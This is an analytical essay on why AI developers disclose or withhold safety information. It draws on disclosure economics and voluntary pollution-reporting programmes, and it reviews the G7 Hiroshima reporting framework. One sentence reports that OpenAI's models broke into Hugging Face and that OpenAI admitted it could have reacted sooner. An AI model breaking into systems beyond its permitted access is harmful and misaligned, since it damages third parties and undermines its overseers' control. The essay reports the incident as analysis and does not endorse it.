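Competition gives firms more reason to withhold some facts than others. Smith distinguishes news that helps a firm and hurts its competitors, which the firm is happy to publish, from news that would also help its competitors. A developer whose model resists misuse unusually well can win customers by publishing its test score. If it also publishes the training method behind the score, competitors can copy the method and the advantage disappears. Developers should therefore be more willing to publish results than methods. Smith cites a 2021 study by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina of executives' calls with investors, in which managers sometimes refused to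 answer questions about amounts, locations or dates. The researchers attributed these refusals to an unwillingness to reveal commercially valuable information.

This kind of cost often shrinks over time. Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)* that the cut-off for disclosure falls as the information loses its commercial value. A developer might reveal how it trained a model once it has released a better one, although by then few people may be using the old model.

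Disclosing training data carries its own legal risk. Authors, publishers and artists have sued several developers for copying their work, and a full list of sources would show other copyright holders whether they have a claim. Careful and careless developers that trained on the same unlicensed books have the same reason to withhold that list, so a reader learns little about safety when a developer withholds it.

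In the basic argument, everyone also agrees on what counts as good news. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes two companies trying to convince investors that their businesses are growing fast while assuring governments that their models do not pose unacceptable risks. If an AI model is very good at hacking, an investor may see a valuable product while a government may see a reason to restrict it. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which very good news can provoke someone into harming the firm, so the firm may disclose only middling results.

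A developer in that position would report that its model is capable but not alarmingly so. But in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It said at the same time that only trusted testers would have access to the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, which may have made the disclosure safer to make.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

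The drawbacks of disclosure discussed so far all fall on the developer. Disclosure can also harm people with no connection to the company, and in those cases withholding the information may be the responsible choice.

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

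The case for withholding the methods is strong because replacing cryptography takes a long time. The two companies had planned to spend several years moving their own systems to the new standards and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Until other organisations have also moved, publishing a method could help attackers more than defenders. Anthropic could be more open about HAWK and AES in July because those attacks did not affect any system in use.

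Keeping a discovery secret for several months is valuable while organisations are replacing vulnerable systems. The companies argued that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, but this only limits how long secrecy is useful.

The public has to take the companies' account on trust. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, while the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. These descriptions could both be accurate if an attack is possible but not yet practical, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is the case without details.

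Leaving out the dates is harder to defend than leaving out the methods, because dates would let outsiders judge whether the companies had reported the weaknesses as "promptly" as they claimed. Dates might also help an adversary work out which model found the weaknesses, and therefore how capable a model an attack would need, but the companies did not give this or any other specific reason for omitting them.

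Anthropic and OpenAI did not decide alone how much to disclose, and the government may have wanted even more caution. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) repeats a *New York Times* report that a government agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies told the public that the weaknesses existed and reported them to the government. They revealed much more than if they had stayed silent, but much less than if they had published in full. This arrangement protects the public only if the officials who receive such a report are skilled enough to check it and independent enough to object.

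### The incentive not to find out

In Dye's model, chance decides which firms have information. AI developers choose which tests to run, and a reporting scheme may influence that choice.

If the public thinks 75% of developers have run a test, its estimate for a developer that stays silent is one third. A developer that has not run the test can run it in private, then publish a good result or hide a bad one. Two times in three the result will be above one third, and such results average two thirds. Otherwise the developer stays silent and the public's estimate remains one third. The average estimate is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, so the private test is worth 5/9 − 1/3 = 2/9, or about 0.22.

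Now suppose everyone can see whether the developer has run the test. Hiding a bad result no longer works, because people would infer it from the developer's silence. The developer can therefore expect only the average of all possible results, 0.5. People would give the same estimate for a developer they know has not tested, so running the test no longer improves the developer's expected reputation.

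A bad result can also create obligations, such as the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires at the High threshold. Suppose a test has a one-in-five chance of a result that causes a delay, and that the delay lowers the developer's payoff by 0.3. The expected loss is then 0.06. The developer would still run the test in private, where it gains 0.22, but not in the open, where it gains nothing.

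A scheme can discourage testing by making it visible if readers assume that an untested model is average. Readers have good reason to assume it is worse, because a developer often suspects how a test will turn out, and refusing to run a standard one suggests that it expects a bad result. Readers can draw this inference if developers report under the scheme whether they ran a named test, as well as the result.

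Developers also have reasons to test apart from reporting, since a problem usually does them more harm if it surfaces after release. OpenAI and Anthropic said they test their models' cryptographic abilities partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Companies are probably most tempted to avoid looking for problems when they can expect never to face the consequences, as with small mishaps that nobody outside would notice.

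### Who should join, and what they should leave out

When publishing costs differ between developers, a safer developer may stay out of a scheme that a less safe one joins. Suppose publishing costs half the developers 0.02, perhaps because they have already written most of the answers, and costs the other half 0.14. The public cannot tell which developers have which cost, and its estimate for a silent developer is 0.1. Adding each group's cost to that estimate gives the score above which its members join, which is 0.12 for low-cost developers and 0.24 for high-cost ones. (The silent developers in the two groups average 0.06 and 0.12, and there are twice as many in the high-cost group, which gives 0.1 overall.) A low-cost developer with a score of 0.13 therefore joins, while a high-cost developer with a safer score of 0.2 stays out.

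Joining a voluntary reporting scheme is evidence that a firm has good results and that it has little to lose by disclosing. Firms that already publish a great deal have the least to lose, because repeating a public statement exposes them to almost no new lawsuits or competition. Their reports are also likely to contain the least new information.

A scheme adds disclosure among firms that were already close to publishing. If a standard form and some legal advice cut every developer's cost of publishing from 0.1 to 0.05, the score above which developers publish falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The organisers would see 90% of developers publish, but 80% would have done so without the scheme. Only one report in nine is new, from a developer scoring between 0.1 and 0.2. The most informative participants may therefore be the reluctant ones, who join late because staying out has begun to look bad. That pressure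 may never build if a few prominent developers can stay out without losing customers or influence.

The same reasoning applies question by question, because a developer can join a scheme and still leave gaps.

| Question | Main reason to leave it blank | What a blank suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have a safety policy? | There isn't one | Probably no policy |
| What data did you train the model on? | Copyright suits and rivals | Little about safety |
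| How did the model do on a standard test for dangerous abilities? | An alarming result, or no test | Bad news, if every serious developer runs the test |
| How does the attack your model discovered work? | Criminals could use it | Little, if the developer has admitted that the attack exists |
| What near misses have you had? | Embarrassment, or no records | Very little, since outsiders do not know whether there were any |

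Silence harms a developer least on questions where readers can infer the least from it, so those questions should go unanswered the longest. Answers about policies and committees should be common, since they are easy to give and nearly every large company has something to report.

Developers can also favour good news within the answers they give. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a developer has 50 test results and its readers have the patience for five, it will show them the best five. Careless readers will take those five as typical, when they can conclude only that the other 45 are no better than the worst of the five. The distortion can be large even when each developer has just one result. In the example with a cut-off of one third, the published scores average two thirds,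 although the true average is one half.

Companies nevertheless volunteer more bad news than these models can explain. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that found this for managers' forecasts. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if bad news emerges late. In August 2026 OpenAI admitted in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models from breaking into Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By then the break-in was public and another company held part of the evidence, so OpenAI had much less to gain from silence than it would after a mishap that nobody else had seen.

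## What voluntary programmes did in other industries

Governments and trade associations were asking manufacturers and power companies to cut pollution voluntarily long before governments asked AI developers for safety reports. Researchers can evaluate some of the American programmes unusually well because the law made companies report their pollution whether or not they joined. Since 1987, manufacturing plants above a certain size have had to report their releases of more than 200 toxic chemicals to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. Evaluators of AI schemes usually lack similar data that measure participants and other firms in the same way, both before and after a programme began.

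Most of these programmes aimed at cleaner production, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether firms disclose more. They provide better evidence on who joins a voluntary programme and how much of the participants' later progress the programme caused.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public did not distinguish much between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each firm graded its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described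 the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. By this measure, firms in Responsible Care polluted more than similar firms outside it. They were also larger and better known, and so had more to lose from the industry's poor reputation.

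Responsible Care members then improved more slowly than other firms. After 1990, the yearly rate at which other firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than two. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, which could have made Responsible Care look successful to anyone who didn't compare members with other firms.

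The case against the programme is weaker than these figures suggest. King and Lenox also measured how much each firm improved relative to similar firms. Members did worse on this measure, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between firms. That test relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have measured their emissions more carefully than other firms did, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have done more to improve non-members than members, by drawing campaigners' and neighbours' attention to firms that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's benefits.

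Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a worse result in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data up to 2001 on 3,278 plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. To correct for selection, they used instruments for membership, such as the characteristics of a firm's other plants. These instruments may be invalid, because a firm that runs its other plants badly may also run this one badly, whether or not it joins.

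Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Between 1988 and 2001, participation reduced them by an estimated 2.99 a year for every 100 plants using one statistical method, and by 0.66 using another. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

From 2005, the association required outside certification instead of letting firms grade themselves. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on the emissions of participating plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants in the same period. Accidents are rare enough that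 a study of this size could miss a moderate improvement, but that explanation is less convincing for emissions. Certifiers audited management systems, and a company with a well-documented system can still run a plant that pollutes heavily.

### The 33/50 programme and its disputed success

In 1991 the EPA wrote to the chief executives of companies that released any of 17 high-priority toxic chemicals. It asked them to help cut national releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out, and those that joined did not have to set a target of their own. The agency offered participants publicity and certificates.

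The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. It measured progress from 1988, three years before it sent the first letters, so the total included cuts companies made before they could have heard of the programme.

In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993. After correcting for differences between participants and non-participants, they found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases. It also lowered participants' current return on investment, as one would expect if they were spending money on real reductions.

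In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) later disagreed. They examined firms in 19 industry groups and found that the programme had attracted some of the heaviest polluters. They attributed the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 to a trend independent of the programme. Heavy polluters often still have cheap reductions to make, and some would have made them without the EPA asking.

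The choice of firms matters a great deal even before any statistical correction, as figures in Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, make clear:

| Firms compared | Participants' cut, 1991–95 | Other firms' cut, 1991–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-market-listed firms in the study's main sample (197 participants, 171 others) | 42.4% | 43.6% |
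| All firms in the EPA's data (1,287 participants, 6,143 others) | 41.8% | 30.4% |

Among the listed firms, participants made slightly smaller cuts than non-participants, but among all firms their cuts were 11 percentage points larger. Participants' own cuts are nearly the same in both comparisons, so the programme's apparent success depends almost entirely on which non-participants the researcher chooses.

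In the same paper, Vidovic and Khanna tried to avoid the problem by comparing plants within firms that had already joined. Of 2,034 such plants, 126 had made a separate commitment to the EPA. They had little to gain from doing so, because the agency's recognition went to the parent company. After adjusting for each plant's earlier emissions and its predicted likelihood of joining, the researchers found no link between a plant's commitment and its later releases. However, the comparison plants also belonged to firms that had promised to cut releases. If those firms cut pollution at all their plants, the programme could have worked well and the study would still have found no link.

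Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), by contrast, found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants, although the difference was smaller when it used data on which firms had joined instead of which plants. Economists still disagreed about whether the programme had worked twenty years after it began, even with data that thousands of plants were required to report.

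Darnall and Sides combined nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes and found disappointing results, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Darnall thought this was partly because the programmes' goals were weak. A review of case studies, published in Resources (2007), concluded that voluntary programmes can play a role but found no convincing evidence of dramatic improvement.

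### A registry of good news

The US greenhouse gas registry resembled an AI reporting scheme more closely, because companies took part by filing reports. Congress created it in 1992 and the Department of Energy ran it. A company could report the emissions cuts from one project, such as a power station upgrade, without reporting its total emissions.

Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that electric utilities reported with their actual emissions, which they could calculate because a separate federal rule required utilities to report their fuel use in detail. Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE's voluntary climate registry program*, which covers an early version of the study, reports that about 60% of participating utilities had increased their emissions, while utilities outside the registry tended to reduce theirs from 1995 levels.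 Norris, in *Power Plants Dirtier Than Claimed*, gives the 60% as a share of the companies that had claimed a reduction, a more damaging figure. In either version, many utilities reported reductions while their total emissions were rising.

These utilities need not have lied, because a company that saves 50,000 tonnes at one power station and adds 200,000 at another can truthfully report the saving. It behaves like the salesman in Milgrom's model, who picks the facts that make his product look good. Lyon told Norris that "the company will tell you the good stuff and not the bad stuff" unless someone forces it to reveal the rest.

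The comparison cannot establish that joining made companies pollute more. A utility in a fast-growing region has to generate more electricity, and it may also have more reason to advertise its green projects. But the study is strong evidence that the registry's reports were unreliable. A reader who relied on them would often have been wrong about whether a company's emissions were rising or falling, while the compulsory fuel records showed the correct trend.

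Firms can also understate their environmental achievements, and Kim and Lyon extend the theory to this case in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*. A company might do this if it expects shareholders to object to the expense.

According to Lewis (2025), in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, President Bush directed in 2002 that the registry be made rigorous enough for companies to earn credits under a future emissions-trading system, and the Department of Energy issued tighter rules in 2006. In 2025 the department proposed to repeal the requirements for reporting, certification, independent verification and official review. Lewis wrote on behalf of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group that supported the repeal. Tighter rules made more sense while companies hoped to earn credits, but Congress never created a national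 trading system where they could use them.

### ISO 14001 and compliance with the law

ISO 14001 is a standard for environmental management systems, the procedures a company uses to find and correct its environmental problems. The International Organization for Standardization launched it in 1996. A plant that wants a certificate has to review its practices, assign responsibilities and plan corrections, and an outside auditor usually oversees this. Setting up and auditing the system cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant in the early years.

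Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, asked whether certification made plants comply better with air pollution law. Of the 3,709 American plants in their sample, 151 were certified by the end of 2001. The average plant was in violation in 11.4% of months during 2000 and 2001. The researchers estimated what made a plant likely to seek a certificate, then used the result to correct their comparison of certified and uncertified plants. They found that certification reduced the time a plant spent in violation by 7.7 percentage points.

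That effect is large but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about one point to 14. The correction for selection also depends on the assumption that a plant's emissions influence its decision to join but don't otherwise affect its compliance. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that air pollution rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork. They got similar results without it, but then had to make an assumption about the statistical distribution of the influences they couldn't measure.

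The measure of compliance could also be biased. Government regulators decide whether a plant is in compliance, and the regulators the researchers interviewed thought well of ISO 14001. One of them said that very few colleagues would pass certified plants automatically, but even slight leniency would make certification look more effective than it was.

### Why some programmes attract the worst firms

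The five kinds of programme below drew in quite different firms.

| Programme | What a firm had to do to join | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Adopt the codes and grade its own progress | Large, well-known firms that polluted more than similar firms |
| 33/50 | Tell the EPA it would take part | Disproportionately the heaviest polluters |
| Greenhouse gas registry | Report reductions of its own choosing | Many utilities whose total emissions were rising |
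| ISO 14001 | Build a management system, usually with an outside audit | Plants with higher emissions and middling compliance records |
| "Performance track" programmes run by the US government and some states | Prove a record of superior performance | Good performers only, because the rules excluded the rest |

A simple calculation explains much of the pattern. Suppose membership of a programme is worth 10 to a clean firm and 30 to a dirty one, because the dirty firm has more to fear from regulators and lawsuits. If joining costs each firm 5 in paperwork, both join, but the dirty firm gains more and has no reason to change anything else.

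Now suppose that members have to meet a demanding standard. The clean firm already meets it, but the dirty firm would have to spend 40 to do so. Only the clean firm joins, so the programme's members are excellent, but the programme has not made them any better.

The programme does some good if the dirty firm can reach the standard for 20, because the firm then joins for a benefit of 30 and has to clean up to get it. Potoski and Prakash explain the success of ISO 14001 in roughly this way, arguing that certification takes real work but brings a reputation worth the expense. A sponsor therefore has to set a standard that is neither trivial nor out of reach, and raise the value of membership if it wants to demand more.

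Membership helps a dirty firm only while outsiders find it hard to judge the firm for themselves. King and Lenox compare such a programme to a smoke screen, which makes good and bad firms look alike. After an accident, a member can point to its membership as proof that it took normal care. Kim and Lyon, cited by Vidovic and Khanna, found that utilities were less likely to join the greenhouse gas registry where environmental groups had more members. A company that exaggerates is more likely to be caught in such places, so it gains less from joining.

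A shared reputation also gives both clean and dirty companies a reason to join. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself. A large, clean company may join to protect the industry's reputation and hope that others follow, while a dirty company joins to use that reputation to hide its own record. Outsiders who see only the list of members can't tell the clean ones from the dirty ones.

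These findings concern pollution, so they do not establish that secretive firms join disclosure schemes. The theory of disclosure predicts that firms with little left to reveal join first. A company that publishes many policies but has a poor safety record could fit both patterns, and a scheme that covers policies would suit it well.

### Programmes that ask for disclosure itself

Each year, on behalf of investors, CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project) sends large companies a questionnaire about their emissions and climate plans. Companies can decline to answer, so researchers can study what makes them respond.

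Companies disclose more under pressure from shareholders and regulators. Reid and Toffel's 2009 study of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, found that companies became more likely to disclose to CDP if shareholders had filed environmental resolutions against them or others in their industry. The threat of state regulation had a similar effect, even when it was aimed at other industries. In 2021, Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan found that environmental activism by shareholders increased what companies voluntarily disclosed about their exposure to climate risks. The effect was stronger when the activists were institutions such as pension funds, and stronger still when those institutions tended to hold shares for a long time.

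These results are the most encouraging for anyone who wants to raise voluntary disclosure, because the information itself changed. They suggest that shareholder pressure mattered as much as the questionnaire. The questionnaire gave shareholders something specific to demand, but all the companies could answer it, and those under pressure responded more. However, activists may target companies they expect to give in, in which case some of the disclosure would have happened anyway.

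A company can also answer a questionnaire without reducing its emissions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Whether voluntary GHG disclosure could help improve subsequent GHG performance* that much research has examined whether disclosures reflect a company's performance, but very little has examined whether disclosing improves it. Companies also differ widely in how they take part, so *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* separates those that offer basic transparency from those that pay for outside verification of their emissions.

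*Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (Kim and Cheng, 2024) examines how firms with poor environmental records on the two main American stock exchanges weigh the pressure to disclose against the harm disclosure might do them. Earlier work had assumed that these firms publicise good news and hide bad news. Kim and Cheng found support for a different explanation, based on how strongly environmental issues affect a firm's finances.

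The United Nations Global Compact requires even less than CDP. Companies endorse broad principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and report each year on their progress. Nobody verifies the reports. In a 2015 study of about 3,000 American firms between 2000 and 2010, Berliner and Prakash found that members did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on the more superficial ones. The study can't rule out that firms joined because they already expected trouble. Even so, a Global Compact report was poor evidence that a company had improved.

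### What compulsory reporting adds

A legal duty to report also covers firms that would not volunteer. In 1990, 130 of the roughly 1,500 chemical firms that King and Lenox studied belonged to Responsible Care, while the law required all of them to report to the Toxics Release Inventory. The difference in coverage is smaller when measured by plants, because the members were large firms that owned about a third of the plants.

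Mandatory reporting has gaps too. The inventory exempts plants with fewer than ten employees and those that handle only small amounts of the listed chemicals. It also relies on each plant's own figures, which still need to be verified. But the law sets a common list of chemicals, so a plant can't report only the ones that make it look good, as a utility could with its projects under the greenhouse gas registry.

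Christensen, Hail and Leuz reviewed the research on corporate sustainability reporting in 2021 to predict the effects of a mandate. Most of the evidence came from firms that had chosen to report, and the authors warned that it might not hold for firms required to report by law. They expected the effects of a mandate to depend heavily on enforcement and on how specific the standards are, since firms required to report can still use boilerplate.

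A British rule offers a more direct test. From 2013, it required listed companies incorporated in the UK to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, so researchers comparing it with other countries have to separate the effects of the two policies.

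The researchers could measure emissions before the rule because plants in the EU's carbon market already had to report them. Much of the information was therefore public, but in a plant-by-plant database that few investors would have searched. The rule made companies add up their emissions and print the total where shareholders would see it. This is some evidence that collecting known facts in one document can change what companies do, even if it adds little to a strict count of new disclosures.

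These findings don't show that a mandate always beats a voluntary scheme, because the British companies differed from the American chemical firms in almost every respect and no study has compared the same firms under both arrangements. The evidence does clearly show that most eligible firms did not join voluntary programmes, even when those that joined accounted for much of the pollution. In 33/50, fewer than one in five of the firms in the EPA's data took part, though participants had produced more than 60% of the emissions in 1988.

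### How far the comparison with AI holds

One lesson from the greenhouse gas registry applies directly to AI. A scheme should ask developers for totals, such as every test they ran for a given danger, because developers that can choose which examples to report can mislead readers even when each example is accurate.

The independent measurement behind these studies is the hardest thing to reproduce for AI. Anyone with a utility's fuel records can work out its carbon emissions closely. There is no comparable record of how well an AI developer tests its safeguards. Its spending on computing power, for instance, may indicate how large a model it trained, but not whether anyone tried seriously to make the model misbehave. Outsiders can check some of a system card's claims by running their own tests, but only after the model is released.

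Researchers can estimate how much a scheme increases public disclosure without an equivalent of the toxics inventory, because they can read what every developer publishes, whether or not it has joined. They would need such an inventory to check whether the disclosures are true.

The small number of AI developers makes their schemes harder to evaluate, but it may also make them work better. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. They cite Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less because the government regulated their business. They also knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant,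 and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

Like the nuclear companies, AI developers are few and share a reputation, since a serious accident at one would bring suspicion on all. But they compete fiercely, and few of the schemes they have joined have the backing of a regulator that can shut down a model. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, lists an outside threat and impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes. The disappointing results of certification in Responsible Care suggest that evaluators should also examine outcomes as well as procedures.

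New AI laws may eventually require some reporting of the kind that made the pollution studies possible, but much will depend on who can read the reports. The Toxics Release Inventory was public and covered both members and non-members of Responsible Care, so academics with no connection to the industry or the EPA could use it to test the programme. If AI developers report only to a regulator, the regulator will be able to make such comparisons, but outside researchers will be unable to check the results.

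## The G7 Hiroshima reporting framework: who reported and what was new

The OECD publishes every report it receives under the G7's Hiroshima framework, so outsiders can compare a company's answers with what it had already made public. In the first round, the leading American developers mostly repeated or linked to existing documents. Smaller firms probably disclosed more new information, but few of them build the most powerful models.

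### How the framework works

In 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as reporting publicly what their systems can and cannot do. The OECD turned the code into a questionnaire. It tested a draft with 20 organisations in 10 countries in mid-2024, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by an advocacy group. The OECD opened the final version in February 2025.

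That version had 39 questions in seven sections. The first four sections covered risk assessment, security, transparency about models, and company governance, including incident handling. The other three covered labelling AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. Most questions were open-ended, and participants could answer at any length.

Under the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a participant must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove a participant from its list for giving inaccurate answers or acting contrary to them, but someone else would first have to discover the problem.

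In its current notice, the OECD also tells participants to leave out confidential, proprietary and other sensitive information. A company can decide that something is no longer confidential, but an employee filling in the form will probably find it easier to use material that the company's lawyers have already cleared for publication.

### Who reported in 2025

Thirteen companies promised to take part when the framework opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). All 13 did, though Amazon's report appeared only on 31 October. The OECD had 19 reports by the end of April 2025 and 24 by late November. The Indian company Infosys added a 25th in December.

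*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24 participating organisations. Japan had nine of them and the United States had seven. Canada and Germany had two apiece, and the other four came from South Korea, Israel, Denmark and Romania. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as a South Korean preparatory school and a German consultancy that mostly described how it advises clients. TELUS Digital, a Canadian firm, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of how much the public learned about advanced models.

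Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI did not report. Meta and Mistral must have known what the OECD would ask, because they were among the 17 organisations that helped to design the framework. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists all 17 by name. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them had submitted a report. That figure is slightly unfair as a measure of participation, because the 17 include a French testing laboratory and a non-profit group, which, unlike Meta and Mistral, would have had little to report as developers.

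No Chinese developer reported either. The framework's first version was open only to organisations based in countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or had adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. This rule excluded organisations based in China. According to Bogen and colleagues, it also excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

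### Version 2.0 and the list in November 2026

On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched a simpler version of the framework, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms. OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives the exact number as 57 organisations. The new version keeps the seven sections but changes some of the questions, and participants now tick boxes as well as writing answers.

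By 30 November the OECD's list showed 35 reports from 2026. Sixteen came from organisations that had reported before, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The other nine first-round participants, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks, had not filed again, although more than a year had passed since their reports. Their old reports were still on the site. Meta, Mistral and xAI were still not on the list.

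The remaining 19 reports came from newcomers. Cohere, a Canadian language model company, is the most prominent developer in this group. Many of the others, such as the Paris metro operator RATP and the advertising company Criteo, mainly use AI or build services with it. OpenText, one of the 17 designers, also reported for the first time.

Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, but none of the first 25 participants were. France holds the G7 presidency in 2026. Nine of the first 24 participants were from Japan, which launched the Hiroshima process during its own presidency. Organisations seem to respond when their own government takes an interest in the scheme. If so, the framework has probably led some of them to write reports they would not otherwise have written, although those reports may contain little that is new.

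The OECD will include reports submitted by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis. Sixteen organisations have now reported twice, but their reports are hard to compare over time because the form has changed. A company that ticks a box for a practice it didn't mention in 2025 may not have been asked about it then.

### Three studies of the first round

Perset and Fialho Esposito's OECD paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), analyses the first 20 reports and describes what organisations said about each subject. According to the OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Companies with consumer products published system cards or similar documents, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts.

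The twenty reports come from a single round, so they cannot show whether transparency grew, although OECD (2025) presented the analysis as evidence of "growing transparency efforts" among leading developers. The analysis is more useful as a description of what participants were willing to write about themselves.

Ema and colleagues interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants in April and May 2025. Seven were Japanese companies, and the others were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce. The researchers spoke to each company for 30 to 45 minutes, usually to the people who had written its report, and promised anonymity. They also invited the other eight participants, including Anthropic, but could not interview them.

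Some interviewees told the researchers that they had answered mainly by reorganising public information, while others had needed to collect new data inside their companies and prepare further documents. This is the most direct evidence on added disclosure in any of the three studies, and it suggests that the framework led some participants to disclose new information and others to disclose little that was new. Ema and colleagues do not say how many companies were in each group.

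These two studies covered only participants, so they can help explain why firms joined but not why others stayed away. Bogen and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, deliberately included organisations that knew about the framework but had not reported. They read all 24 reports, gathered 110 survey responses, and interviewed people from companies, civil society groups and the team that designed the framework.

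The survey has its own limits. The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. These respondents probably know more about AI governance than most of the industry, yet about half had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author has since joined Amazon Web Services, though the study is not flattering to large developers.

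Bogen and colleagues found that reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and that a third used links extensively. Larger firms with many public documents tended to link to them, while smaller organisations wrote their answers out. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most companies also did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do.

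None of the three studies compared each answer with what the company had already published. That comparison is the best available test here of whether the reports disclosed anything new, and even two of the shorter reports show how much the result can vary.

### Anthropic and Preferred Networks compared

When the OECD published the first 19 reports, it promised "unprecedented transparency" about how leading developers manage risk (*A milestone in international AI transparency*). In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 36 of the 39 answers refer the reader to the company's Transparency Hub, a part of its website that describes its policies and practices, and most of those answers contain nothing else.

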